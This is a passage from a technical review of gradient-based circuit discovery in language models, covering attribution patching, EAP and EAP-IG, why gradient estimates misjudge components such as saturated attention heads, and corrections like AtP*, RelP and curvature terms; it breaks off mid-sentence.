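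*a′* doesn't have to come from a corrupted prompt. If *a′* is an average activation, the same formula estimates the effect of mean ablation. If *a′* is zero, the estimate becomes minus the activation times its gradient, which approximates the effect of zero ablation and needs no second prompt. Nanda uses a version of this on attention patterns to see which of a head's connections between tokens matter on a given text.

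### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to edges. Let *z* be the output of a component *u* on the clean prompt and *z′* its output on the corrupted prompt, and let *x* be the total input of a later component *v* on the clean prompt. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

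At first sight this needs a separate gradient for each edge. It doesn't, because the input of *v* is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Changing one term of a sum by some amount changes the sum by the same amount, whichever term it is. The slope with respect to an edge is therefore the slope with respect to the whole input of *v*, and all edges into *v* share it. In the same way, all edges out of *u* share the difference between its corrupted and clean outputs. (Nanda's implementation treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as fixed.)

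In GPT-2 small, 157 components write to the residual stream: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The stream is read by 445 inputs: three for each head, one for each MLP layer, and the final logits. Two forward passes supply the 157 differences, and one backward pass supplies the 445 gradients. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of one difference and one gradient, and a single matrix multiplication can calculate them all. The number of edges still grows roughly with the square of the number of components, but a dot product takes almost no computation compared with a run of the model.

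The attribution patching estimate for a component is the sum of the scores of all edges that leave it. Two highly ranked edges with opposite signs can therefore cancel, leaving the component with a score near zero. This is one reason to score edges even when the question is about components.

### Averaging the gradient over several inputs

EAP uses the slope only at the clean prompt. Suppose the output measure rises by the same amount as an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching in the corrupted value lowers the output measure by 1. But EAP multiplies the change in activation, −2, by the slope at 2, which is 0, so its score is 0.

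Averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values improves the estimate. The slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score becomes −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the exact effect of −1.

This idea comes from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for finding which parts of a network's input matter most to its output. Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has almost the same formula as an older way of scoring input tokens, one with the same weakness at flat points. They carried the remedy over and called the result EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

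$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L(e^{(k)})}{\partial x_v}, \qquad e^{(k)} = e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')$$

The first factor, the change in the output of *u* between the two prompts, is the same as in EAP. Here *e* and *e′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and *e*⁽ᵏ⁾ is a blend of the two. The model runs on each of the *m* blends, and a backward pass for each gives the gradient at the input of *v*. The score uses the average of these gradients.

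With five steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. In the IOI example, the two prompts differ only where one has the second "John" and the other has "Sally", so the blends match the clean prompt at every other position. At that position, the first four blends give the model a vector partway between the two names, which corresponds to no word. The last blend is always the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP.

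Blended inputs also let researchers use the KL divergence as the output measure, since its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but generally not on a blend. The KL divergence is convenient for tasks with many right answers, where it's hard to pick two tokens to compare. However, Hanna and colleagues warn that a search based on it may miss components that make the right answer less likely.

Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps after trying between 2 and 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than. Three or more gave about equally faithful circuits, and five left a margin for error. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few are enough here. Ranking edges may not require an accurate average. Also, a clean and a corrupted prompt probably produce fairly similar activations, whereas integrated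 gradients usually compares an image with a blank one.

### Blending the input or the activation

The toy calculation above varied only one activation, whereas EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, which changes every downstream activation at the same time.

Varying a single activation has a mathematical guarantee. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$L(a') - L(a) = (a' - a)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\Big|_{a + t(a' - a)} \, dt$$

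so with enough steps the score approaches the exact effect. For one component this is pointless, because a single patched run gives the same number. A method that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 makes it affordable by blending the activations of a whole layer together, one layer at a time, since the heads in a layer do not feed into one another. The number of passes still grows with the model's depth. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups of components (the embedding, 12 layers of heads and 12 MLP layers), so five steps for each comes to 125 forward and backward passes per prompt pair.

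Blending the input takes five steps, but adding more isn't guaranteed to bring an edge's score closer to its exact effect, because the gradients at each step are measured with all the other components changed too. Even so, when Hanna and colleagues compared the two approaches on six tasks, the circuits were about equally faithful. A simpler method, which averages the gradients of just the clean and corrupted prompts, did worse than EAP-IG on only one of the six tasks, subject–verb agreement.

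The table compares the cost of scoring all of GPT-2 small's edges on 100 prompt pairs, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 3,249,300 | 0 | 3,249,300 |
| EAP | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs, 5 steps | 700 | 500 | 1,700 |
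| Blending activations layer by layer, 5 steps | 12,700 | 12,500 | 37,700 |

EAP-IG takes four to five times as much compute as EAP, but about a two-thousandth as much as exact patching. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, scoring the edges with EAP-IG took less time than testing the finished circuits.

### From a write-up to the default method

Nanda developed attribution patching while working at Anthropic and later published it as an informal write-up, which other papers date to 2022 or 2023. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017. The write-up already contains the edge version, called "direct attribution path patching". That version estimates the effects of denoising, so it takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, while EAP takes it on the clean prompt. The gradients at the two prompts can differ, so the two versions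 can rank the same components differently.

Nanda presented the technique as a way to generate hypotheses, to be confirmed with more rigorous methods. He suggested, for example, patching only the components with the highest estimates. Patching measures their effects exactly, so it catches overestimates. Underestimates are a bigger problem because a component whose estimate is too low to be selected is never checked.

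Syed and colleagues turned the estimate into a complete discovery method, which they named EAP. They scored every edge and kept those with the highest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, this recovered the manually found circuit better than ACDC did, although ACDC uses exact interventions. They found the result surprising, especially because many individual scores were far from the exact effects.

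By 2026, researchers routinely used EAP-IG in work that was not mainly about circuit discovery. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses it to study how steering (changing a model's activations directly) affects whether the model refuses a request. The paper's stated reasons are that direct patching is too slow across a dataset and that EAP-IG did best in earlier comparisons. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies it to models that express too much confidence in their answers, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to decide which part of a model to edit when a fact needs changing. *MINAR* (2026) extends EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks, which process nodes and links instead of text.

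In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used EAP-IG to look for the circuit that makes a model continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing or an event. Neither prompt has a single right answer, so their output measure is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. They ran EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs in each of four models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. When several edges joined the same two components, they added up the edges' absolute scores and treated the edges as one connection. They describe the scores as an approximate ranking of candidates, which they then tested by patching and ablation. They did not use EAP-GP, a newer variant that adapts the path to avoid flat regions, because it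 is reportedly about five times slower than EAP-IG.

Papers that name the same method sometimes give different formulas for it. *Wired for Overconfidence* and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* both define plain EAP as an activation times its gradient. Apart from the sign, this estimates the effect of zero ablation, not of patching in a corrupted activation, and the two estimates can disagree about whether an edge belongs in the circuit. Punzo and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues for EAP-IG, but the formula Punzo and colleagues give blends activations, while the original blends input embeddings. A paper's code may well differ from its printed formula, so anyone reproducing a circuit should check both.

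### Scoring without a corrupted prompt

EAP and EAP-IG need corrupted prompts that match the clean ones token for token, which can be hard to find. Punzo and colleagues started with 20,000 prompt pairs. They kept 16,305 after removing implausible sentences, and 9,532 after also requiring the noun and the verb to be single tokens in all four models. In less regular text, there may be no natural way to change one detail without changing anything else.

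In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose spectral circuit analysis, which scores components from paraphrases instead. It uses gradients with respect to the weights rather than the activations. These gradients show how each weight would have to change to improve the model's performance on the task. Gradients from paraphrases of the same prompt should be similar in ways that relate to the task and differ only in ways that depend on the wording.

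1. Write 100 examples of the task with five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient for every paraphrase and average the five, so that the effects of wording partly cancel.
2. Group the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads of each layer and one for its MLP. In each block, stack the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the gradients are largest. Keep the few directions that account for 95% of their total squared size.
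3. Score each component by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how consistently the 100 gradients in its block point the same way. The second measures how much of the retained directions lies in the component's own weights, adjusted for how many weights it has.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They patched the highest-ranked heads with corrupted activations and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On the six GPT-2 tasks they discuss in most detail, the ranking did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, or better. Ranking heads by gradient size alone did worse on all six, so the decomposition seems to help. In the main run on IOI, the method's top ten heads were all in the manual circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Across three random seeds, an average of 9.3 of the top ten heads were in the manual circuit, as were 16 of the top 26.

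The method needs about as much computation as EAP-IG. For 100 examples with five paraphrases each, it runs 500 forward and backward passes, the same number that EAP-IG runs for 100 prompt pairs with five steps. On GPT-2 small this takes up to three minutes, but storing gradients for so many weights takes about 50 GB of memory and another 80 GB of temporary storage. The method has not yet been scaled to models with billions of parameters.

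An EAP score estimates the result of a particular intervention, so a researcher can run the intervention and measure the estimate's error. A spectral score doesn't estimate the result of any particular intervention, so it can't be checked this way. It has no sign, so it can't distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover, and it ranks components but not edges. For attention heads, it leaves out the weights that determine where each head attends. In Pythia-160M, the two heads that the method singled out as specific to IOI had almost no effect on the task in a causal test. The method also doesn't fully remove the need for corrupted prompts, which Zhang and colleagues still used to check the rankings.

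## Why gradient estimates misjudge components

Many EAP scores are close to the exact effects they estimate, but some are too small by a factor of ten or more.

Take a model whose output measure depends on a single activation *a* through the sigmoid function, σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value gives

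$$\text{exact effect} = \sigma(-2) - \sigma(6) = 0.1192 - 0.9975 = -0.878$$

The slope of the curve at 6 is only 0.00247, so attribution patching gives

$$\text{estimated effect} = (-2 - 6) \times 0.00247 = -0.020$$

The patch removes most of the output, but the estimate is about 45 times too small, so a ranking by estimates would put this component near the bottom. The slope is correct at *a* = 6, where lowering *a* to 5.9 changes the output very little. The estimate is wrong because the patch lowers *a* by 8, and the slope changes over that range.

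The error depends on where one measures the slope. At the corrupted value the slope is 0.105, so the denoising estimate is 0.84, close to the exact 0.878. Averaging the slope at five points between the two values, as integrated gradients does, gives an estimate of −0.78. The same curve can also produce an overestimate. If *a* falls from 0 to −8, it starts where the curve is steepest, with a slope of 0.25, and the estimate is −2.0, four times the exact effect of −0.5.

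### Saturated attention

Attention heads contain this curve. A head scores the query at one position against the key at each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. As Kramár and colleagues point out, if only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's score. The worked example therefore describes a head that puts 99.8% of its attention on one token in the clean run and 12% after the patch. At 99.8%, the weight is saturated, meaning that small changes to the query or key barely change it, so the gradient is close to zero.

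Kramár and colleagues looked for this effect of saturation in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a corrupted version about Beijing. They ranked the attention components by exact effect and again by estimated effect. The estimates ranked many queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these changed the attention weights substantially, as we would expect if saturation caused the errors. When they recalculated the softmax exactly and approximated only the rest of the model, most of the misplaced components moved up.

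MLP neurons have a similar problem. Their activation function is almost flat for clearly negative inputs, so a neuron that is off in the clean run has almost no gradient at its input, even if the corrupted prompt would switch it on. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by patching each neuron's output, after the activation function. This doesn't change the result of an exact patch, but it makes the effect being estimated more linear.

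This workaround doesn't apply to edges, because an edge changes the input of a later component, before that component's softmax or activation function. Kramár and colleagues warn that edges into MLPs can therefore become false negatives, which are components or edges whose exact effect is large but whose estimated effect is small.

Missing a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes GPT-2 small continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. This circuit needs the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer. EAP did not give that edge a high score, but the other methods they compared did. EAP's circuits also contained many heads with no incoming edges. Such heads receive nothing from the clean prompt, so the researchers pruned them, which left no circuit at 100 and 200 edges. EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until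 they had 1,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues do not say why the score was low, but saturation could be responsible, since it can affect edges into MLPs.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, is another nonlinear step. Kramár and colleagues analyse it with a toy model that only divides a vector by its length.

Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (0, 1). Both have length 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged, and the correct output after patching is (0, 1). The ordinary linear estimate is (1, 1), because the gradient ignores any change along the clean vector's direction. Treating the length as fixed, as Nanda does, gives the right answer. But if the corrupted vector is (1.2, 0.1), which differs from the clean one mainly in length, the ordinary estimate is off by 0.02 and the fixed-length estimate by 0.20.

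Fixing the length therefore helps when a patch turns the vector without changing its length much, which is most likely when a researcher patches the whole residual stream. Patching a single head usually changes the stream only slightly, and Kramár and colleagues expect the ordinary gradient to do better in that case. They did not test this in a trained model.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

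A component's direct effect on the output reaches the logits through the residual stream, with every later component held fixed. Its indirect effect comes from the changes it causes in later components. The two effects often have opposite signs, for example when later heads compensate for a patch.

Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, and the gradient estimate gets the second one wrong by 10%:

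| | Exact | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Indirect effect | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The 10% error in the indirect effect has become a 90% error in the total. If the estimate had erred in the other direction, the indirect effect would be −0.81 and the total 0.19. The absolute error would still be 0.09, but the component would look almost twice as important as it is, instead of almost unimportant. The estimate of the indirect effect is more likely to be wrong than that of the direct effect because the indirect effect passes through more softmax and activation functions.

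To check whether this happens in practice, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates improved most with a remedy for cancellation. This ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three neurons it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect routes. Three neurons on one prompt pair are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Kramár and colleagues also found that the problem depends heavily on the prompts, so it matters less in averages over many prompt pairs.

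The softmax and layer normalisation can produce a similar offset within a single step. When attention to one position falls, the softmax raises it at the others, and when one term of the residual stream shrinks, normalisation enlarges the rest. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes both as self-repair and alters the backward pass to reduce their influence on the gradient. However, the same compensation occurs when a researcher patches the component, so a gradient that includes it may estimate the exact effect well, even if redundancy makes that effect understate the component's role.

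Effects can also cancel between prompts, which Kramár and colleagues found to be frequent on IOI. The exact effects cancel too, so a low average score is not in itself an estimation error. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates, but they average the exact effects with their signs. A component whose effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others can therefore have a high estimate and an exact score near zero. This is a false positive, which is easier to correct than a false negative.

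### An output measure with no slope

The third cause is the metric, and it affects every component. The KL divergence from the clean model's output is zero in the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is its minimum. The slope of a smooth function is zero in every direction at its minimum.

Suppose the clean model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, and a patch makes them equally likely. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.37, but the gradient estimate is 0, as it would be for every other component. Because every score is 0, this failure is easier to notice than the other two, although rounding may leave tiny non-zero scores that produce a meaningless ranking. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures specific to each task, such as the logit difference.

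EAP-IG avoids the problem by using blended inputs. As Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Patching*, computing the scores from KL divergence then has an advantage, because researchers typically judge finished circuits by the same measure.

### What the estimate leaves out

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a general expression for the error. Attribution patching keeps the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so its error is the rest of the expansion. If δ = *a′* − *a* is the change that the patch makes to the activation, then

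$$\text{exact effect} - \text{estimated effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. It describes how the slopes change as the activation moves away from its starting value. The first term, half the Hessian quadratic form, is therefore the curvature of the output measure in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ contains everything else, and it is at most cubic in the size of the patch:

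$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

where *L*₃ limits how fast the Hessian can change between the two activations. Doubling the size of a patch doubles the estimate, but it quadruples the quadratic term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight. Estimates are therefore least reliable for large changes.

With the KL divergence, the estimate is zero, so the two error terms make up the whole effect. In the sigmoid example, the error is −0.859, of which the quadratic term accounts for −0.079 and the remainder for −0.780. The curve is so flat at 6 that its curvature there is also small, and the quadratic term misses most of the drop at lower inputs. The decomposition holds for any sufficiently smooth measure, but the quadratic term isn't always the larger of the two error terms.

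In Zhang and Wang's measurements, adding the quadratic term usually made the estimates more accurate. For GPT-2 small's heads, it reduced the median error from 5.1% to 1.3%. But for IOI in Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that adding the term roughly doubled the error for the most important heads, from 22% to 47%.

They also tested the cubic bound, estimating *L*₃ from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2 small, most failures were in the first block, and the estimated *L*₃ fell steadily from there to the last block. This makes sense because a change in an early block passes through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend across blocks.

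### Local curvature or the rest of the network

Kramár and colleagues attribute saturation to the first nonlinear step after a patched activation, such as the softmax after a query. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient estimates comes instead from how the whole downstream network responds.

The main evidence compares two curvatures for MLP neurons, both taken with respect to the neuron's value before the activation function. The local curvature is that of the activation function itself, *f″*. The full curvature is that of the final output measure, including everything downstream. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Using the local curvature to correct the gradient estimates produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

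These numbers show that a neuron's local curvature alone can't predict the error. They don't establish that it contributes little. If *g* is the output measure as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives the full curvature as

$$\frac{d^2 L}{dz^2} = g'(f(z))\, f''(z) + g''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term multiplies the local curvature *f″* by the slope *g′* of the downstream network. This slope differs greatly between neurons, so *f″* could correlate poorly with the full curvature even if the downstream network were linear and the second term vanished. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, ½*f″*δ², also omits the slope, which might account for some of its very large errors.

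Their own results for each type of component suggest that the local step matters more. The table gives the median error of the estimates relative to the exact effects.

| Component | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 5.1% | 4.1% | – |
| Neuron, after its activation function | – | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
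| Whole residual stream after a block | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

Patching a neuron before its activation function has the same true effect on the model's output as patching it after, and the downstream network is the same in both cases. The only difference is that the gradient estimate for patching before the activation function also has to approximate that function. In Pythia-410M, this raises the median error from 4.3% to 35.2%. Unless the sampled neurons differ in some important way, most of the error must come from the neuron's own activation function.

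By contrast, Zhang and Wang must be right about the output of an attention head. That output is computed after the head's softmax, so any remaining error comes from later in the network. Kramár and colleagues found saturation in the queries and keys, which Zhang and Wang did not measure separately. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different places in the model. Kramár and colleagues' second cause, cancellation, is also a downstream effect.

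Nanda expected estimates to be worse for large units than for small ones, and the last row of the table supports this. Patching the whole residual stream changes far more than patching one head, and the estimate's median error is about ten times as large.

### How large the errors are

In an early study, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge scores in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation strings. The correlation was weak, with the estimates accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the exact scores (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that the estimates make edges look about twice as important as they are.

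The slope is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope near one half means the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. With equal spreads, a correlation this weak is enough to produce that slope, so the slope does not imply that every estimate is twice as large as it should be.

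Some estimates were clearly too large, though. Syed and colleagues examined the worst one by gradually moving the edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start predicted too large a change. Other outliers, all edges from the embedding, showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. EAP-IG also measures gradients at blends of embeddings, so the same concern applies to it.

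Hanna and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge scores in GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact scores at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges. Since most edges hardly matter to a circuit, Hanna and colleagues think this advantage explains why EAP-IG's circuits are more faithful.

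Zhang and Wang also focused on the most important components. For each model and task, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact scores. The table shows the results for plain attribution patching.

| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
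| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Errors on IOI stay between 15% and 22% from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, while those on factual recall are above 40% in every model. The type of corruption may explain part of this gap. The clean and corrupted IOI prompts differ only in a name, but for the other two tasks Zhang and Wang replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary, which can push activations much further from their clean values.

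These errors are large enough to change which heads a researcher would select. On IOI, the five heads with the highest estimates included 78% to 88% of the five with the largest exact effects, depending on the model. On factual recall, the overlap was only 31% to 47%.

The output measure makes a smaller difference. For neurons in the last block of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the error was 33% with the logit of the right answer, 39% with the logit difference and 41% with the log-probability. They used the log-probability in their main experiments, and it adds one more softmax at the end of the model.

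#### The seventh most important head

A head in GPT-2 small shows what one such error does to a circuit. On IOI, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero) has an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, less than a quarter of that, and ranks it 27th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, but in the original IOI circuit it is one of the two previous token heads.)

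A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest estimates, matching the size of the manual IOI circuit, would miss L4H11, which ranks 27th by estimate but seventh by exact effect. The selection would still include 25 of the 26 heads with the largest exact effects, a 96% overlap that doesn't reflect how important the missing head is.

Zhang and Wang consider this typical of heads with large clean activations. For these heads, changing a name in the prompt produces a large δ, and the omitted terms grow fastest when δ is large.

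#### Errors that recur

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in gradient estimates are largely systematic. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign, and a component misjudged on one set of prompts was usually misjudged similarly on another. Averaging over more prompts removes random errors but not systematic ones, so a larger dataset can produce a very stable ranking that is wrong about the same components every time.

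A researcher also cannot find the misjudged components by looking for high scores, because a large estimated effect does not necessarily have a large error. L4H11 had a modest score but a large error.

### Why false negatives are harder to catch

Nanda's safeguard of patching the components with the highest estimates, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, removes false positives at little cost.

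Verification can't catch false negatives, because it covers only the components with the highest estimates. If a researcher verifies the top 26 heads for IOI, all 26 measurements are exact, but they don't show that L4H11 is missing. The only certain way to find missing components is to patch everything below the cut-off as well, which requires the computation that the estimates were meant to avoid. With 100 prompt pairs, verifying the top 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small takes 100,000 patched runs, and checking the other 31,491 takes more than 3.1 million.

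For this reason, Kramár and colleagues judge a method by how many runs it takes to find and verify the *K* components with the largest exact effects. One important component far down the ranking can account for most of those runs, because the researcher has to verify everything above it first. In Pythia-12B, finding 90% of the top components took far fewer runs than finding all of them, even with their improved estimates. The false negatives were a small minority, but they could not be identified from the estimated scores. Any check for them has to measure the exact effects of components that the ranking would have discarded.

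## Correcting estimates and checking them with a few exact measurements

Researchers can improve the estimates so that fewer important components rank low, or they can use a limited number of patched runs to find what the estimates missed. Both draw on the same compute budget. A patched run measures one component's exact effect on one prompt and takes one forward pass, so a correction that takes more compute than that per component is worse than measuring the effect directly. Useful corrections improve many estimates at once.

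### Recomputing the softmax and dropping gradients

Kramár and colleagues call their improved version of attribution patching AtP*. It has one remedy for saturated attention and another for effects that cancel.

For saturation, AtP* recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. To score a query:

1. Take the query from the corrupted run and the keys from the clean run, and compute the attention weights they produce together.
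2. Subtract the clean attention weights.
3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the attention weights, and add up the results.

$$\text{estimated effect} = (w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

In the sigmoid example, *a* fell from 6 to −2. The exact effect was −0.878, but attribution patching estimated −0.020. The sigmoid stands in for the attention weight, and nothing nonlinear comes after it, so recomputing the sigmoid gives the exact effect.

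Keys take more work to correct, because the queries at all later positions can attend to the same key. Redoing the whole softmax for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues instead rescale the existing attention weights, since changing one key leaves the weights on the other positions in the same proportions. If three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.2, the other two become 0.48 and 0.32. The time then grows with the square of the length, as it does for ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

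GradDrop remedies cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each block of the model. Each time, it sets the gradient through that block's output to zero, which removes every route through the block. The final score is the sum of the absolute estimates, divided by one less than the number of blocks.

The earlier component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect that the gradient puts at −0.99, so its original estimate is 0.01. If the whole indirect effect runs through one later block of a 12-block model, dropping that block leaves an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the component's own block leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, ten times the original estimate. This equals the exact effect only by coincidence. GradDrop discards the sign and is meant only to keep such a component from looking negligible.

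On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components, and GradDrop corrected the neurons whose rankings were furthest off. GradDrop needs as many extra backward passes as the model has blocks, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. The extra passes help less when estimates are averaged over many prompt pairs, because averaging already reduces the cancellation problem.

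### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the attribution patching formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method traces a network's output back to its inputs, giving each part a share of the output under rules that are meant to keep the total constant. In their experiments, the rules differ from ordinary gradients in only three places:

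- **Layer normalisation:** the rule treats the divisor as a constant, as Nanda did.
- **Activation functions:** the common function GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule treats this factor as a constant.
- **Gates:** Qwen2 and Gemma 2 multiply two signals together inside their MLP layers. Multiplying each signal by its own gradient credits both with the whole product, so the rule halves the credit.

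Like attribution patching, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with exact effects on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The table shows the correlations for five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
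| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A bad estimate for a single layer can greatly lower the correlation, and the first MLP layer is probably responsible here. It works almost as an extension of the embedding, and attribution patching estimates it poorly. The gains were smallest in attention, where the correlation was already high in most models and the researchers kept the ordinary gradient.

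The result is less encouraging for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was 0.622, so the estimates account for only about 39% of the variation in the exact effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all half the right size would still have a correlation of 1.

RelP does not remove saturation either. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, which raises its output by 1.96. The gradient at −3 predicts a change of −0.06 and RelP's rule predicts 0.007, so an edge that switches the neuron on would still look unimportant.

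GIM is the method of *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, which reduces the influence of self-repair on the gradient. When Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18% to 55%. This is unsurprising, since exact effects include self-repair. GIM's purpose, however, is to find edges that make a faithful circuit, and Zhang and Wang accept that their test does not count against it there. (EAP-GP, the slower variant of EAP-IG that steers around flat regions, also aims at faithful circuits.)

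GIM did better in a second test by Zhang and Wang, which covered all the heads of Pythia-410M on 20 factual prompts. It cut the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it may improve the estimates for a typical head but worsen them for the few that a researcher would select. AtP* cut the error to 2.9% in the same test, but this is weak evidence about AtP* because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version and describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues. They also scored the heads' outputs, whereas the recomputed softmax in AtP* corrects the scores of queries and keys.

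### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own remedy is to add the quadratic term that attribution patching leaves out. With *g* for the gradient, δ for the change in the activation and *H* for the Hessian, the corrected estimate is

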